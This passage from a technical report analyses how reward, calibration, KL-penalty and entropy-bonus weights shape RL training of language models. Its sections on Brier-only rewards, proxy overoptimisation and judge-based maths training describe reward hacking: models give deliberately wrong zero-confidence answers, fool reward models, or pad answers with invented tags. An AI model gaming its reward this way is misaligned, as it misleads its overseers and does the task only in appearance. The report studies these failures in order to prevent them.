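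Their sweep of this weight is one of the few in this area that its researchers describe as non-monotonic. They tried weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, and report that performance collapsed at 0.3. Accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, was 54%, 37%, 56% and 55%. This is the only large fall at 0.3 among the six datasets for which the paper gives the full comparison. On the same questions, the F1 score for abstaining at the right times, which is closer to the target quantity, fell only from 74.7 to 71.5 before returning to 74.9. Each weight had a single training run of 20 steps, so one unlucky run at 0.3 would explain the results at least as well as a real dip in the response curve.

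### Rewarding calibration alone

Instead of abstaining, a model can state how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A standard reward for calibration is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The maximum reward is therefore zero.

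When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can earn the maximum reward of zero without knowing anything. It only has to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0. A serious attempt with a 60% chance of success earns −0.24 on average, even if the model correctly states 60%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already trained to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training on calibration alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell from 63% to 0%.

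The target quantity therefore improved as far as it could. This is the limiting case of raising the weight on calibration, and a perfect optimiser would have found the same solution. The developer wanted informative confidence in serious answers, but the Brier score alone doesn't measure whether an answer is serious.

Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem if its weight is large enough. Let correctness have a weight of 1 and the Brier score a weight of k. A model that states its true chance of success, p, then earns on average

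$$p-k\,p\,(1-p)$$

When k is 1, this simplifies to p², which rises with p, so a better answer always earns a higher reward. When k is 2, it becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. On questions the model would probably get wrong, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence then earns a higher reward than an honest attempt.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, on easy and hard questions from two maths problem sets and from a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing.

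| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 | 32 | 53 | 42 | 63 | 21 |
| Correctness + Brier (k = 1) | 95 | 31 | 51 | 40 | 63 | 20 |
| Correctness + Brier (k = 2) | 95 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 10 |
| Brier only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first, second and last rows fit the algebra. Adding the Brier score with a weight of 1 reduced accuracy little or not at all, and using it alone made accuracy collapse on every dataset. The results at a weight of 2 were mixed. On HotpotQA, the model gave up mainly on hard questions, as expected. On the hard BigMath questions, its accuracy didn't change, even though it was right less than a third of the time and so could have gained reward by giving up on many of them. On DeepMath, it gave up on everything, even though it had been right on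 about half the easy questions.

The formula therefore identifies which behaviour earns more reward, but can't predict whether a given run will learn it or where the run will stop. On BigMath, the model may never have sampled enough deliberately wrong answers with low confidence to learn that they earned more reward. On DeepMath, giving up may have spread from hard questions to easy ones, as refusals did in the trivia experiment. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when such behaviour appears to future work.

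Another calibration score, the logarithmic score, is riskier because its penalty for misplaced confidence has no upper limit, so no finite weight on correctness can guarantee that better answers receive a higher reward. In an artificial guessing task, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained on correctness plus the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. A model trained with the Brier score instead reached 34.4% accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Tan and colleagues also tested the logarithmic combination and found that accuracy fell to zero on DeepMath, with large losses on their modified HotpotQA.

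### How the repairs compare

For calibration, the simplest repair is to ensure that a right answer given with zero confidence never earns less than a wrong one given with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that this condition, combined with a valid calibration score, removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If correctness has a weight of 1, the Brier weight can be at most 1. Damani and colleagues use exactly 1, and their model's average calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. They also tried applying the calibration-only reward just to the tokens that discuss and state the confidence, so that it could not directly change the answer. This prevented the collapse and kept accuracy at 62.0%, but the calibration error was higher, at 0.08.

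Che and colleagues recommend the same kind of reward as a replacement for abstention. The model must answer every question in training and report its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards how much confidence an answer needs before a user sees it. The penalty for errors then affects only this cutoff, so no value of λ can train the model to refuse everything. They give correctness twice the weight of the Brier score. At equal weights, the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a correct answer. This curve is nearly flat when p is close to zero, so the model would have little incentive to improve on very hard questions. In their three runs with the smaller model, the share of questions above the cutoff rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activations and did not test whether the model could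 state it in words.

Bottman and Oblomkov keep the option that always earns a reward and adjust the ratio. They advise measuring p on the model that will be trained, then choosing a pr/b above 1 with some margin but below the ceiling. This range is narrow on code, where a ratio of 1.25 led to a long dip and 3 led to many false alarms. If the developer needs a ratio below the threshold, they suggest rewarding honesty generously first and cutting the reward once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder logic task, three runs followed this schedule, all starting from the same model trained with the higher reward. They ended 78 to 82% honest, compared with 20 to 47% for runs that used the lower reward from the start. Runs with the same final weight can therefore end very differently depending on the earlier weights.

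The adjustment by Pan and colleagues is the least disruptive, since it keeps abstention in training and changes only how much each abstention counts. It also has the smallest measured benefit, with a better abstention score than the unadjusted reward on 17 of 31 datasets. It may not help once a model has stopped answering, because the method estimates p̂ from attempted answers and makes no adjustment when a group has none. Having the model report its confidence avoids this problem and gives the developer more information than a refusal does. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with a fixed reward for abstaining and then asked it for its confidence, the calibration error was 0.31, about ten times that of the model trained to report confidence directly.

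## What do sweeps of the KL penalty show?

A typical sweep of the KL penalty plots reward or answer quality against the coefficient, and the best result can come from a middle value. Reward or quality is then non-monotonic in the coefficient, but closeness to the reference model, which the penalty targets, may still have increased with each increase in the coefficient.

### The reward-to-KL ratio

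Suppose the objective has one reward with weight w and a KL penalty with coefficient β. Dividing the objective by β gives w/β times the reward, minus the KL divergence, and doesn't change which policy is best. The best policy therefore depends only on the ratio w/β. Halving β has the same effect on it as doubling w, so a sweep of the KL penalty is also a sweep of the reward's weight in the opposite direction. In a real run the two changes can differ, for instance because doubling w also doubles the size of the updates unless the algorithm rescales them.

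Write λ for the ratio, r for the reward that training optimises and q for the true quality of an output. The exact solution from earlier in the report gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{d\lambda}=\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Cov}(r,q)$$

As the KL penalty weight β falls, the reward and the KL divergence can only rise or stay level. True quality rises as long as higher-scoring outputs tend to be better, and falls once they tend to be worse.

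A small example shows all three. The reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time, and a harmful answer that fools the scorer 0.1% of the time. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1. With w at 1, the best policies have these averages:

| β | Reward | True quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
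| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 6.86 |

True quality peaks at 0.5, even though training is perfect and both weighted terms respond exactly as the developer expects. The problem is the reward, which is only a proxy for quality.

### Proxy overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then trained a language model on a proxy's scores with PPO and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

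The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here a describes the initial gain and b how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxy models had about the same a but a smaller b, so their curves peaked at a larger d. The peak's position is very sensitive to a/b. If a/b increased from 2 to 3, the best KL divergence would rise from about 7 to about 55. A KL coefficient that suits one reward model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

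Gao and colleagues think the true score declines mainly because of answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, because this was true for the range of lengths in its training data. Random errors in the proxy don't explain the decline. The paper proves that if the proxy were the true score plus independent noise, then under simple assumptions the true score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly.

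Most of these runs had no KL penalty, and the famous curve's horizontal axis is distance travelled during training, so the curve is not a weight sweep. In a separate experiment that varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the score level off earlier, so it acted like early stopping. If this holds generally, a sweep of β run to convergence should trace the same hump, with large-β runs stopping before the peak and small-β runs going past it.

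The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that these results could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

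### Does distance measure the right thing?

If a reward model fails on answers that are unfamiliar to it, the penalty should ideally target that unfamiliarity, but the KL penalty measures distance from the starting policy. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to separate the two. They trained the reward model to predict the answers in its own training data as well as score them. They counted a token as unsupported if that data gave no reason to expect it at that point. The proxy reward model agreed with a gold model on 76% of comparisons when answers contained only supported tokens, but agreement fell to 58%, not much better than guessing, when answers contained unsupported ones.

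Dai and colleagues' method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the other values alone. The gold score kept rising during training with all three sizes of proxy. With KL penalties at several coefficients, the gold score kept rising only near the initial policy, whereas the new method avoided overoptimisation much further away. These results suggest that the hump in a KL sweep partly reflects a poor choice of penalty, which no value of β can correct. However, the main experiments again used a gold model, and Dai and colleagues point out that human preferences are less consistent than a gold model's.

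A second approach is to steer training away from sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the model loses much of the score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploits often sit on such peaks. One way to avoid them is gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients. Another is to reset the reference by periodically replacing it with the current model, while keeping the KL penalty.

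Resetting the reference policy directly tests the reward-to-KL ratio. The best policy for the first stage is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the best policy for the second stage is the original reference reweighted by exp(2r/β). After i stages, the result is the same as a single run with β/i. If only the optimum mattered, a developer could lower β instead of resetting.

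When summarising Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% when trained with a tuned, fixed KL penalty. Resets also did better with two of the other three models, by 8 and 16 points, and half a point worse with the third. Lowering the penalty coefficient β in stages, to β/2 and then β/3, did better than keeping it fixed but worse than resets.

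Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets work by leading training to flatter regions. Another possible reason is that their code put the KL estimate in the loss, where the usual estimator penalizes a different divergence from the one in the derivation, so the equivalence may not have held exactly in their runs. Either way, two runs with the same nominal ratio can produce very different results.

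The same paper shows that how useful a KL penalty is depends on how easily a model can exploit the reward. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths, with either a fixed rule or a small language model judging correctness. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were really correct.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
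| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a rule set the reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy in the smaller model and made little difference in the larger one. When a judge set it, the penalty kept the larger model from learning to fool the judge. Smaller models trained without regularisation filled their answers with brackets and invented tags. The researchers used a single, untuned KL coefficient of 0.05, so gradient regularisation may have less of an advantage over a well-chosen penalty than the table shows.

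### An old sweep in detail

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports a sweep of ten KL coefficients for ordinary PPO, which the paper uses as a baseline for the alternative it proposes. The table gives the average reward over the last 50 batches (400 outputs) of each run. The scores come from a second reward model, trained on different prompts from those used to train the reward model that PPO optimised.

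| KL coefficient | Average reward | Gap to the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | −2.77 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | −2.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | −1.85 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −2.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | −2.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.35 | −2.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | −2.13 | 0.28 |

Reward peaks at a KL coefficient of 0.2. The decline above 0.2 is expected in theory, since a stronger penalty holds the model nearer to a reference that scores poorly. The decline below that needs another explanation, because with perfect training the reward that PPO optimises would be highest at a coefficient of zero.

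Mukobi and colleagues blame the low scores on unstable training. Overoptimisation could also lower the second model's score, but the first model's score would rise as it did so, and the two reward models usually agreed closely. Across their hyperparameter sweeps, the loss exploded in 37% of the PPO runs, and the reward increased in only 15%. Untrained LLaMA-7B scored −2.73 on the paper's test prompts, so the runs with coefficients up to 0.1 seem to have gained nothing from training.

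Anyone who has tuned PPO would expect an interior peak, because a weak penalty risks instability and a strong one prevents learning. The table does not measure how close the model stays to its reference, so the peak is not evidence that the KL penalty fails to keep it close. If the sweep contains a reversal, it is in the reward, which fell by 0.92 when lowering the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1 doubled the reward's relative weight.

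Individual scores for one of the paper's PPO models have a standard deviation of 1.76, so an average of 400 scores has a standard error of about 0.09. The differences in average score between coefficients of 0.25 and 0.4 are too small to interpret. The fall in score from a coefficient of 0.2 to 0.1 is about ten times the standard error, but that error reflects only variation from sampling outputs, and there was just one run per coefficient. The researchers repeated PPO with 20 random seeds, but only at their best settings. They also chose the other settings for a run with a coefficient of 0.2 and held them fixed, which favours 0.2. A lower learning rate might have made the smaller coefficients work.

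Their own method behaves as the theory predicts. It repeatedly samples 16 answers, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it, with a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of zero gave the highest reward, but the model's outputs became very similar. At 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the outputs were almost as varied as before training. One model trained without the penalty responded to a question about how an ice cream machine works with a notice that the user had violated community standards. Putting more weight on the reward therefore increased it but reduced variety, which the reward did not measure.

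Safety training should show a similar trade-off when the reward is a reasonable guide to safety. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewards models for confidence, measured as low average entropy per token. The idea is that models with some safety training already refuse harmful requests more confidently than they comply with them. For Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy was 0.48 in safe responses and 1.16 in harmful ones. After training, the model resisted 99.1% of attempts to bypass its safeguards, up from 84.3%, and its score on a maths benchmark rose from 49.0% to 51.2%.

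The KL penalty is meant to preserve general ability, which the confidence reward does not measure. One would expect the smallest coefficient to give the highest safety score and the greatest loss of general ability. Safety and closeness to the reference model would then trade off, and neither would reverse direction as the coefficient changed. In the extreme case, a model could earn the maximum reward by confidently giving the same refusal to every prompt, and a KL penalty may not prevent this, for the reasons given in the previous section.

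### When a larger coefficient does not pull harder

Whether a larger β pulls the model more strongly towards the reference, as the argument has assumed so far, depends on how the code estimates the divergence and where it uses the estimate. The two estimators introduced earlier are K1, which is log(π/π_ref), and K3, which is r − 1 − log r, where r = π_ref/π.

Code can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. K1 has no average effect in the loss, as mentioned earlier, and a short derivation explains why. Over outputs sampled from the current model, its average gradient is

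$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

The first step holds because the reference model is frozen, so its gradient is zero. The last step holds because probabilities add up to one. The resulting term does not contain the reference model, so it cannot pull the trained model towards it.

A case with two possible outputs, A and B, is enough to compare the placements. The reference chooses each half the time, and the model now chooses A 80% of the time. A single parameter v controls the model's choice. As v increases, the log-probability of A rises at a rate of 0.2 and that of B falls at a rate of 0.8. With K1 in the loss, the average gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The gradient from a single sample still pushes v up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.4β. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 therefore makes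 this noise ten times larger without pulling the model toward the reference.

The next table gives the average pull for each placement and what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. A positive pull means the penalty moves the model in the example back towards the reference.

| Estimator and place | Pull in the example | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
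|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +0.22 | Stable | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at 1 and one other value | Unstable at 0.05, 0.3 and 1 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse at all four | Partial or complete collapse at all four |
| K3 in the loss | +0.30 | Stable | Stable |

A figure caption and the main text of the paper disagree on whether the second unstable value for Qwen is 0.1 or 0.3. When training with K1 in the loss was stable, Qwen did about as well as with no penalty, as expected from the algebra. Llama's results don't get steadily worse as the coefficient increases, since training was stable at 0.1 but not at 0.05. This might happen if noise destabilizes some runs but not others.

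The negative number for K3 in the reward is more worrying than the zero. K3 is never negative, and it is large for outputs that the model has made much rarer than they are in the reference. In the example, the penalty is 0.10 for A and 0.58 for B. The model already chooses B less often than the reference does, and the larger penalty trains it to choose B even less. Here a larger β pushes the model *away* from the reference, which would be a true reversal in the quantity the penalty targets. With some other probabilities, it pulls the model towards the reference. Shah and colleagues derive the general result that putting K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the KL divergence with the models' roles swapped. They attribute the collapses to the resulting bias and to high variance.

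Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's average relative gains were 6% on maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, for either estimator, if the samples come from the current model. In a shorter comparison on Qwen at a coefficient of 0.1, K3 in both places did best on the science questions.

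With either stable placement, a smaller coefficient led to higher accuracy. This ordinary trade-off agrees with the rule-based results of Ackermann and colleagues, since a check against the known answer is hard to exploit. The pattern changed when training used outputs from older versions of the model, a common way to save time. In runs with Qwen3-4B on number puzzles, training was unstable without a KL penalty but stable with a coefficient of only 0.005, as long as K1 was in the reward or K3 in the loss. A small penalty can therefore help training optimise the reward, which may also be why the smallest coefficients did so badly in the PPO sweep.

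### Has anyone measured the divergence rising?

A reversal in closeness to the reference model would mean that the KL divergence rose with its coefficient. Papers by Gao, Dai and Ackermann, with their colleagues, each plot quality against KL divergence for several coefficients, but their discussions of these plots don't mention a larger coefficient leaving the model further from its reference. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts like early stopping, which suggests that a larger coefficient keeps the model closer.

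The two faulty placements would be the best place to look, but Shah and colleagues report only accuracy for those runs. They tracked divergence for the two stable placements, and compared the placements with each other rather than comparing different coefficients. They also measured the divergence with the models' roles swapped. It stayed lower with K3 in the loss, as expected, because K3 in the loss minimises a token-by-token version of it. A sweep with K3 in the reward that recorded the ordinary KL divergence before the model collapsed would test whether the reversal in the two-output example also happens in a language model.

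## What do sweeps of the entropy bonus show?

A larger entropy bonus generally raises a model's entropy, as developers expect. They add the bonus to keep accuracy rising during training, but accuracy can improve at small coefficients and then fall at larger ones.

### Why reasoning models lose entropy

Reasoning models often lose most of their entropy early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) traces it to tokens with positive advantages. The model mostly samples tokens that are already probable, so raising their probability concentrates the distribution further. Negative advantages have the opposite effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an entropy of 0.018 with ordinary GRPO, 0.015 when trained without negative-advantage tokens, and 0.88 when trained without positive-advantage tokens.

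Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for a simplified policy, the gradient of the reward is never larger than twice the entropy. A collapse in entropy to near zero could therefore almost stop training, even if the model has settled on a poor way of answering. Developers add the bonus to prevent this.

Low entropy doesn't always mean low accuracy, though. Jin and colleagues measured the correlation between the two on seven benchmarks, and it ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following one.

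### How a small bonus causes an explosion

*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* reports the opposite failure, an entropy explosion, at a coefficient of 0.005 but not at 0.001. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B put most of the probability for its first token on a few sensible words. By step 40, the distribution was almost uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the model wrote nonsense.

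The size of the vocabulary is one cause. An even choice between two sensible words has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, while an even choice among 150,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.9. The bonus is therefore far larger when every token is equally likely than when the probability is split evenly between two good continuations.

Long outputs make the problem worse. A nonsensical token makes the next one harder to predict, so uncertainty early in an output can spread through the rest of it. Normally, only a few tokens in a solution have high entropy, often words such as "Then" that direct the reasoning.

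The exploded model may also be the best one for the objective, depending on how the code averages the terms. The paper's written objective averages entropy over the tokens of an output, so a coefficient of 0.005 can add at most about 0.06. A correct answer adds 1, so a perfect optimiser would not sacrifice reasonable accuracy for the bonus. But standard GRPO also divides the reward's part of the update by the length of the output. The bonus then has the same effect as a bonus on the sum of the token entropies, which could add about 60 for 1,000 tokens. In that case, the exploded model could score best on the objective.

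Shen derives a related bound on how much the bonus can reduce reward. The bound grows with the coefficient, the length of the output and the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and shrinks if more responses are optimal. In an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when only one was.

### Sweeps on maths problems

Jin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about entropy itself. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Each increase reduced both the entropy collapse and the model's overconfidence, as measured by the probability it gave to its own answers.

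In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show that the effect of the entropy coefficient on accuracy depends on the difficulty of the training problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on an easy set of grade-school problems and a hard set from the AIME and AMC competitions. With the hard set, increasing the coefficient at first improved test accuracy and made answers longer. With the easy set, accuracy fell as the coefficient rose. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly with both sets and answers became much longer, which they attribute to an entropy explosion.

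Accuracy on the hard set is therefore non-monotonic in the coefficient. The pattern probably differs on the easy set because the model can already solve many of those problems, so extra exploration finds little that is new and mostly interferes with short, correct solutions.

Other researchers found that the bonus had little effect on overall accuracy. In Shen's experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.2% on six benchmarks with a coefficient of 0.002 and 45.0% without the bonus. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, an ordinary bonus raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 44.2% to 44.5%. Accuracy rose from 21.5% to 28.0% on the 2024 AIME problems but fell from 15.4% to 14.1% on the 2025 ones. Shen also cites earlier work by Cui and colleagues, in which accuracy stayed the same at several coefficients. A comparison that tests only one coefficient can't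 show whether accuracy is flat across coefficients or peaks at one that wasn't tested.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes a training loss with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. To prevent entropy collapse, Mistral relaxed GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. Mistral says a higher limit gives rare but useful reasoning steps more room to grow. It adjusted the limit between 26% and 28% during training to keep entropy stable, and warns that the limit needs careful tuning.

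A higher limit affects only tokens with positive advantages, so unlike the bonus, it doesn't reward the model for useless tokens. It also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28%, entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.018, but average maths accuracy was 44.0%, compared with 45.0% under the usual limit.

### Rewarding rare answers in self-consistency training

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) predicted the coefficient at which an entropy bonus should start to work, and tested the prediction. They studied self-consistency training, which needs no answer key. The model writes several answers to a problem, and training rewards those that match the most common one. The model therefore tends to end up giving the same answer every time, right or wrong.

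Hwang and Hwang's remedy is a bonus for rare answers. If N of the G answers in a group are the same, each of those N answers receives −log(N/G), multiplied by a coefficient c. This rewards variety among final answers rather than tokens, so the bonus doesn't grow with output length. They compared adding it to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation with adding it to the advantage afterwards.

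Suppose seven of eight answers agree. Each of the seven earns 1 for matching the majority plus a bonus of c·log(8/7), and the odd one out earns c·log 8. The odd one out has the higher total if

$$c\,\log 7>1,\quad\text{that is,}\quad c>0.514$$

This threshold applies when the bonus is added before dividing by the standard deviation, because the division doesn't change which total is higher. If the bonus is added afterwards, the division applies only to the reward for agreement. That reward's standard deviation is √7/8, or 0.33, so the division increases the majority's lead from 1 to 3.02, and the threshold becomes 3.02/log 7, or 1.554.

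A model that still gives varied answers needs a smaller bonus after the division. Its groups are more evenly split, so their standard deviation is larger and dividing by it enlarges the majority's lead less. Hwang and Hwang calculate a threshold of 1.375 for this case. With a bonus between 1.375 and 1.554, a varied model should stay varied and a collapsed model should stay collapsed.

They tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 maths problems. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on about half of them. The table gives averages in per cent. A problem counts as collapsed if at least 95% of the model's answers to it are the same.

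| Where the bonus enters | Coefficient | Runs | Collapsed problems | Answers other than the most common | Accuracy | At least one of 32 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0 | 60 | 35.4 | 81.6 |
| No bonus | 0 | 6 | 73 | 6 | 48.1 | 56.1 |
| Before the division | 0.35 | 1 | 75 | 5 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| | 0.45 | 3 | 63 | 9 | 49.3 | 58.1 |
| | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 38 | 36.5 | 71.0 |
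| | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 63 | 24.3 | 76.2 |
| After the division | 0.6 | 5 | 72 | 7 | 48.7 | 57.2 |
| | 1.2 | 3 | 48 | 14 | 48.1 | 64.1 |
| | 1.45 | 3 | 13 | 34 | 40.4 | 70.8 |
| | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 72 | 15.8 | 69.5 |
| | 2.3 | 1 | 0 | 87 | 7.7 | 63.3 |

The thresholds were close to the predictions. With the bonus added before the division, all three runs at 0.45 collapsed and none of the six at 0.6 did. With the bonus added after the division, two of the three runs at 1.2 collapsed and the third was moving toward collapse. At 1.45, the bonus prevented collapse in all three runs on the 104 problems for which the theory predicts this. The change between 1.2 and 1.45 fits the predicted threshold for a varied model, 1.375, better than the one for a collapsed model. However, the share of collapsed problems was still rising slowly at 1.45, so longer training might have ended in collapse.

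Variety, the target quantity, increased with the coefficient in both versions. The small dip at 0.35 comes from comparing one run with an average of six. With the same random seed, the share of answers that differed from the most common one rose from 4.7% without a bonus to 4.9% at 0.35.

Accuracy changed little below the threshold and fell above it. At a coefficient of 0.6 before the division, all six seeds had lower accuracy than without the bonus. Accuracy fell further as the coefficient rose, to 24.3% at 0.8 before the division and to 7.7% at 2.3 after it. The table also leaves out two failed runs, one at 0.8 and one at 1.8, in which the model stopped giving answers in the required format and nearly every output reached the 3,072-token limit.

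The first part of this fall happened because the model gave its most common answer less often, not because that answer became less accurate. The most common answer was right on 50.4% of problems without the bonus and on 51.8% with a bonus weight of 0.6 before the division. With a weight of 1.8 after the division, it was right on only 39.8%, so the larger bonus also made the most common answer less accurate.

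The extra variety is useful if something can pick out the right answer. When a separate model chose the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus at 0.6 before the division and 52.6% without it. The untrained model reached 60.3%, so on these problems the bonus recovered only part of the accuracy lost in self-consistency training. Such a bonus also cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove, for a single problem in isolation, that a term which treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by probability.

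In another of their experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions with ten options, and an added term pushed the options' probabilities towards equality. As the term's coefficient slowly rose, a collapsed model recovered at about 0.24. As it slowly fell, a varied model collapsed at between 0.10 and 0.12. A run at 0.18 could therefore end up collapsed or varied, depending on which state it started in.

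### A threshold for pooled answers

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) derives a critical coefficient for a different bonus. The paper studies how self-consistency training on many problems can lead a model to give the same answer to all of them. Because the problems share parameters, a slight general preference for one answer can grow. Ding's bonus rewards the entropy of the answers pooled across a batch. With yes-or-no answers, a model that is certain of yes on half the problems and of no on the rest earns the full bonus.

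For majority votes among three samples, the general preference dies out if the coefficient exceeds

$$\beta_c=\frac{\tfrac12-6\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}{4\,p\,(1-p)}$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives its preferred answer to a problem. The threshold is 0.5 when p is 0.5, about 0.31 when p is 0.7, and zero once p reaches about 0.79, so a coefficient above 0.5 is always enough.

This limit is close to Hwang and Hwang's threshold of 0.514 only by coincidence. Their threshold depends on the group size and falls to 0.241 for groups of 64. Their bonus also keeps the model's probability spread over several answers to each problem, which lowers accuracy, whereas Ding's lets the model put all its probability on one answer per problem as long as the answers differ between problems. In simulations of the simplified model, Ding's bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy.

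The result was worse in a small Transformer that Ding trained to compare sums of digits. The bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a rule that had nothing to do with the task. That rule kept the pooled answers balanced, as intended, so the failure was in the wider property. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, but in Hwang and Hwang's multiple-choice experiments, the answers to most questions did collapse onto the same letter, as one would expect if shared parameters link the questions.

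### Adaptive and clamped bonuses

A fixed coefficient can work early in training and fail later. In one of Shen's runs, entropy was stable at first but began to fluctuate wildly after about 200 steps. Several methods therefore adjust the coefficient during training.

Zhang and colleagues set a target of 40% of the model's initial entropy. The coefficient rises by a small step when entropy is below the target and falls when it is above. Their method also gives a larger bonus on harder questions, and none once a fifth of the model's answers to a question are right. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each part separately and with both together, and compared the results with those from a tuned, fixed coefficient. The averages below cover four maths benchmarks.

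| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 46.0% |
| Tuned fixed coefficient | 48.8% |
| Adjustment for difficulty only | 53.7% |
| Adjustment towards the target only | 53.5% |
| Both adjustments | 55.4% |

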